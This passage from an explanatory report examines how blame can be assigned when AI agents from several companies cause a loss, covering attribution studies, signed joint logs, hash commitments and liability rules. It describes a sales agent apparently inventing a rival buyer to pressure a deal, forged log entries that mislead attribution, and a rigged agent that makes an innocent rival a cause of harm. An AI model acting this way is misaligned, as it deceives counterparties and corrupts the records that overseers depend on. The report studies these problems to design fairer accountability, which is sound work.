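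None of these experiments used agents from separate companies, with each company holding part of the log. The closest is *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which started with complete records and removed information. A model given the agents' instructions, inputs and outputs named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the outputs, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) found a much bigger difference after attacks on groups of agents. A score for identifying the problem agent rose from 29.7% with the systems' ordinary records to 95.5% with linked records.

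Chen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information for every agent, but an investigator hired by X would more likely have X's complete records and almost nothing from Y or Z. The researchers also normally gave the model the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with full records fell to 59% and 26%. Companies in a dispute often disagree about what the correct outcome was.

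### Several causes, or none

Accuracy in tracing a failure to its source drops sharply when more than one party is at fault. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agents in a simulated rehabilitation clinic could work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Using the full procedure, the best model identified the exact source in 68% of cases with one planted fault but only 29% of cases with several.

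*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of failures in telecommunications work from users' complaints. On average, the method found 36% of the true causes, and only a fifth of the steps it flagged as causes were true causes. More capable models were not reliably better at this, so the next generation of models may not solve the problem.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that agents should give their accounts separately. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, one model's accuracy fell from about 85% to 36% when the agents read one another's assessments before voting, because many of them added the same innocent analyst to their votes. An arbitrator might therefore collect each company's account before showing it the others. Unlike the simulated agents, though, a supplier would have something to gain by shifting the blame.

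Multiple agents may often contribute to the same failure. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) ran teams of agents on school maths problems and planted faults in their work. Several agents solved each problem, and another was responsible for combining their answers correctly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the combining agent had both contributed, so a method that names only one culprit would have wrongly cleared the other.

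Du and Chen also simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault. Language-model judges blamed someone in every run, even though "none" was an option. A marketplace that used such a judge to settle disputes automatically could charge an innocent company after every sudden market swing.

Audita, Du and Chen's own method, gives each party a degree of responsibility:

*ρ* = 1 / (|*C*| + |*K*|)

Here *C* is a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the harm, and *K* is a set of other actions that the analysis holds fixed. If correcting Z's unclear figure, Y's misreading or X's failure to check would alone have saved the circuit, all three companies score 1, so the scores can't be used as shares of the bill.

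Suppose an energy retailer raises its price if at least 20,000 households switch to it in a day, and 30,000 do. At least 10,001 of them would have had to stay away to prevent the increase, so each household's agent scores 1/10,001, which is far too low to support a claim against anyone. Audita also doesn't cover harm that builds up without a clear moment at which it happens, such as a slow price rise.

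A company that contributed to a loss is at fault only if it broke a duty. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in their incidents, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. In the data centre, a rule that agents must label power figures clearly would put Z at fault, while a rule that they must confirm unclear figures would put Y at fault. Companies cannot settle which rule should apply by keeping better records, so they have to agree on it beforehand or a court has to decide.

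### How companies could keep a joint record

Better records would still help with ordinary disputes, in which one company made a clear mistake and denies it. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies on a shared platform combine their logs, and Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handoff. Drawing on these and other proposals, a joint record could work like this:

1. Each agent has an identity tied to a verified company, which other companies can check before they deal with it.
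2. Each company signs an entry whenever its agent sends, receives or acts on something. Only the holder of the company's key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes recording the agent, the model, the time, the tool it called and a hash of the tool's inputs.
3. Each entry lists the earlier entries that the agent relied on. In Audita, this commits the company to an explanation of why its agent acted.
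4. A record-keeper, such as the marketplace, adds the entries to a joint log. At regular intervals it calculates one hash from the new entries, chains it to the previous one, as in Ng and colleagues' harness, and gives every company a copy.
5. The companies use a common format, so that an investigator can put the entries together.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. Srinivasan considers this the kind of tracing that courts would need to analyse liability. OpenTelemetry's tracing format assigns one trace ID to a whole task. Each step has its own ID and includes the ID of the step that led to it. If X's agent passed the trace ID to Y's and Y's passed it to Z's, X could discover that Z had taken part. But engineers designed the format for finding software faults, and its ordinary records are unsigned. Tracing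 also wouldn't stop Y's agent from misreading an average as a maximum.

Signing log entries makes them much harder to forge. In Du and Chen's simulations, forged entries led their method to blame an innocent party in all 450 attempts when the log was unsigned, and never changed the result when it was signed. But a company could still sign a false entry. Reid and colleagues stress that a signature proves only that the company committed itself to an account of an event, not that the event happened. If the company's key is stolen, someone else could have signed the entry.

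### A sample log for the server purchase

Suppose the marketplace keeps a joint log of the server purchase, and the sales agent mentions a rival buyer to speed up the deal. A shortened log might look like this.

| Entry | Added to the log | Signed by | Event | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Buying firm | The purchasing agent looks up its limit, which is $20,000 | – |
| 2 | Monday 09:05 | Buying firm | The purchasing agent asks for a price for four servers | 1 |
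| 3 | Tuesday 14:10 | Buying firm | The IT manager lowers the limit to $10,000 | – |
| 4 | Wednesday 11:30 | Supplier | The sales agent offers the servers for $18,500 and mentions another buyer | 2 |
| 5 | Wednesday 11:31 | Buying firm | The purchasing agent accepts | 1, 4 |
| 6 | Wednesday 11:32 | Supplier | The sales agent receives the acceptance and reserves the servers | 5 |

An arbitrator could be confident that the manager lowered the limit before the agent accepted. The firm could not have invented the change after regretting the purchase, because the marketplace received entry 3 on Tuesday. Entry 5 is based on the old limit, and the log contains no sign that the firm told the supplier about the new one. The supplier therefore has a good case for keeping the sale.

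The case is weaker if the two companies could have communicated another way, such as by a phone call from the manager to the supplier on Tuesday. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, their method missed some of the responsibility but did not shift the blame to anyone else.

The log also doesn't show whether the other buyer existed. To find out, the arbitrator would need the supplier's sales records. The arbitrator would also need the sales agent's instructions to see whether anyone had told it to lie. Even instructions that didn't tell it to lie wouldn't prove much about intent, because the agent might have invented the buyer on its own, and the supplier might have known that it tended to do this.

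The log also doesn't show why the purchasing agent didn't look up the limit again. The developer may have left out the check, or the firm may have turned it off. Which one happened matters if the firm wants its money back from the developer.

The answer also depends on how one defines the decisive mistake. The manager made the earliest mistake by setting the limit at $20,000, which would be decisive under a rule like the one in Who&When. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the earlier mistake and did not. If the developer had promised that its agent would recheck the limit before every purchase, the decisive mistake under their rule would be the missing check, so the developer might be at fault.

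### What the companies would have to reveal

Entry 3 would show the supplier the firm's maximum price, so the firm could instead submit a hash of the entry:

*h* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

Here *m* is the entry and *r* is a long random number that the firm keeps secret. If the hash didn't include *r*, the supplier could try likely limits, such as $9,000 and $10,000, until one produced the same hash. In a dispute, the firm would give *m* and *r* to the arbitrator, who could check that they produce the hash from Tuesday. If the firm refused, the arbitrator could assume that the entry would have hurt its case.

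This protects the firm during the negotiation, but the arbitrator still has to see private information eventually. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fault is much harder to establish without the agents' instructions and inputs, which are also what a company most wants to hide. For example, the sales agent's instructions might include the lowest price the supplier would accept from anyone.

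Logs may also contain personal data, such as customers' names and addresses. Reid and colleagues warn that a company cannot take back data it has passed to another, and recommend that agents work with placeholders wherever possible. Data protection law also limits how long companies can keep personal information, so they can't simply store everything in case of a dispute.

A reasonable compromise would be to share only the messages both sides have already seen. Each company would submit hashes of its private entries, keep the originals for a fixed period, and show them to an independent investigator if the loss exceeded a set amount. A buyer with a smaller claim would have less evidence.

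Secrecy about the models also makes investigations harder. Audita tests whether an action caused the harm by rerunning the incident without that action, so both companies would have to keep the old versions of their models and let investigators run them. On the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in only 40.8% of cases, no better than an ordinary language-model judge.

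If a company has lost its logs, an investigator may still learn something from the text its agents wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes adding a traceable signal to text as an agent generates it. According to *Auditable Agents*, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers removed all identity information. Developers would have to add the signal in advance, and knowing which agent wrote a sentence doesn't show whether writing it was a mistake.

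### Rules that need less proof

Because attribution is unreliable, lawmakers and payment networks may prefer rules that need less of it. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A signed log suits that rule because it can show that an agent took part, even when people disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong.

However, a dishonest company could exploit strict liability by setting its agent to place a harmful order only after a rival's agent sends it a message, which would make the rival's message a cause of the harm. Du and Chen tried similar attacks in 600 simulated incidents. The attacker made a rule-following victim a full cause of the harm every time. Under strict liability, the victim might have had to pay, but Audita never found it at fault because it had broken no duty.

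A fixed split needs even less proof. Payment companies in the UK equally share the cost of refunding scam victims, without proving which of them was careless. A marketplace could split losses between a buyer and a supplier in the same way.

Suppose two companies' agents cause a $10,000 loss, only one company was careless, and an investigator has a 72% chance of naming the right one, which is close to the best result on Who&When. If the named company must pay the whole loss, the careless company would pay $7,200 on average and the careful one $2,800. Under an equal split, each would pay $5,000.

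The fault-based rule is fairer here, and it gives the careless company more reason to improve. But it shifts only $2,200 on average, and an expert's report on two companies' agents could easily cost more than that. With the same accuracy, the rule would shift $2.2 million of a $10 million loss, so the report would probably be worth the money. The 72% is only a rough guide, because missing logs would make an investigator less accurate and having just two companies to choose between would help.

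An equal split is also a poor response to fraud, because a supplier that cheats would pay for only half of the harm. A marketplace would need an exception for deliberate wrongdoing, and somebody would then have to prove intent.

When thousands of agents move a market together, there is no obvious pair of companies to split the loss between. A small levy on every purchase by an agent could pay for a compensation fund. Employers in many countries similarly pay for insurance that covers injured workers regardless of fault. A flat levy would give companies no reason to make their agents safer, so the fund would need to charge more for riskier agents.

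| Rule | What the claimant has to prove | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | An agent broke a duty and this caused the loss | Most losses have one clear cause, and investigators usually find it with the records they can get |
| Strict liability | The company's agent helped cause the loss | Investigators can show involvement but not fault, and companies rarely manipulate it |
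| Fixed split | Which companies took part in the deal | Most losses have several causes or are too small to investigate |
| Levy and compensation fund | The claimant suffered a loss that the fund covers | Much of the harm comes from many agents acting at once |

A trial marketplace like the one for comparing monitors could supply some of this evidence. After each planted failure, researchers would give one investigator only the buyer's records, another only the supplier's and a third the joint log, then ask each who was at fault. Some failures should have two causes and some should have none. If the joint log made investigators much more accurate, lawmakers would have good reason to require it and to rely on fault. If it helped only with single mistakes, a fixed split might be better for other failures.

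Marketplaces and card networks could publish the amounts at stake in the disputes they already handle, the cost of investigating them, and how often they could identify a single company at fault. This would show how large real losses are and how often they have several causes.
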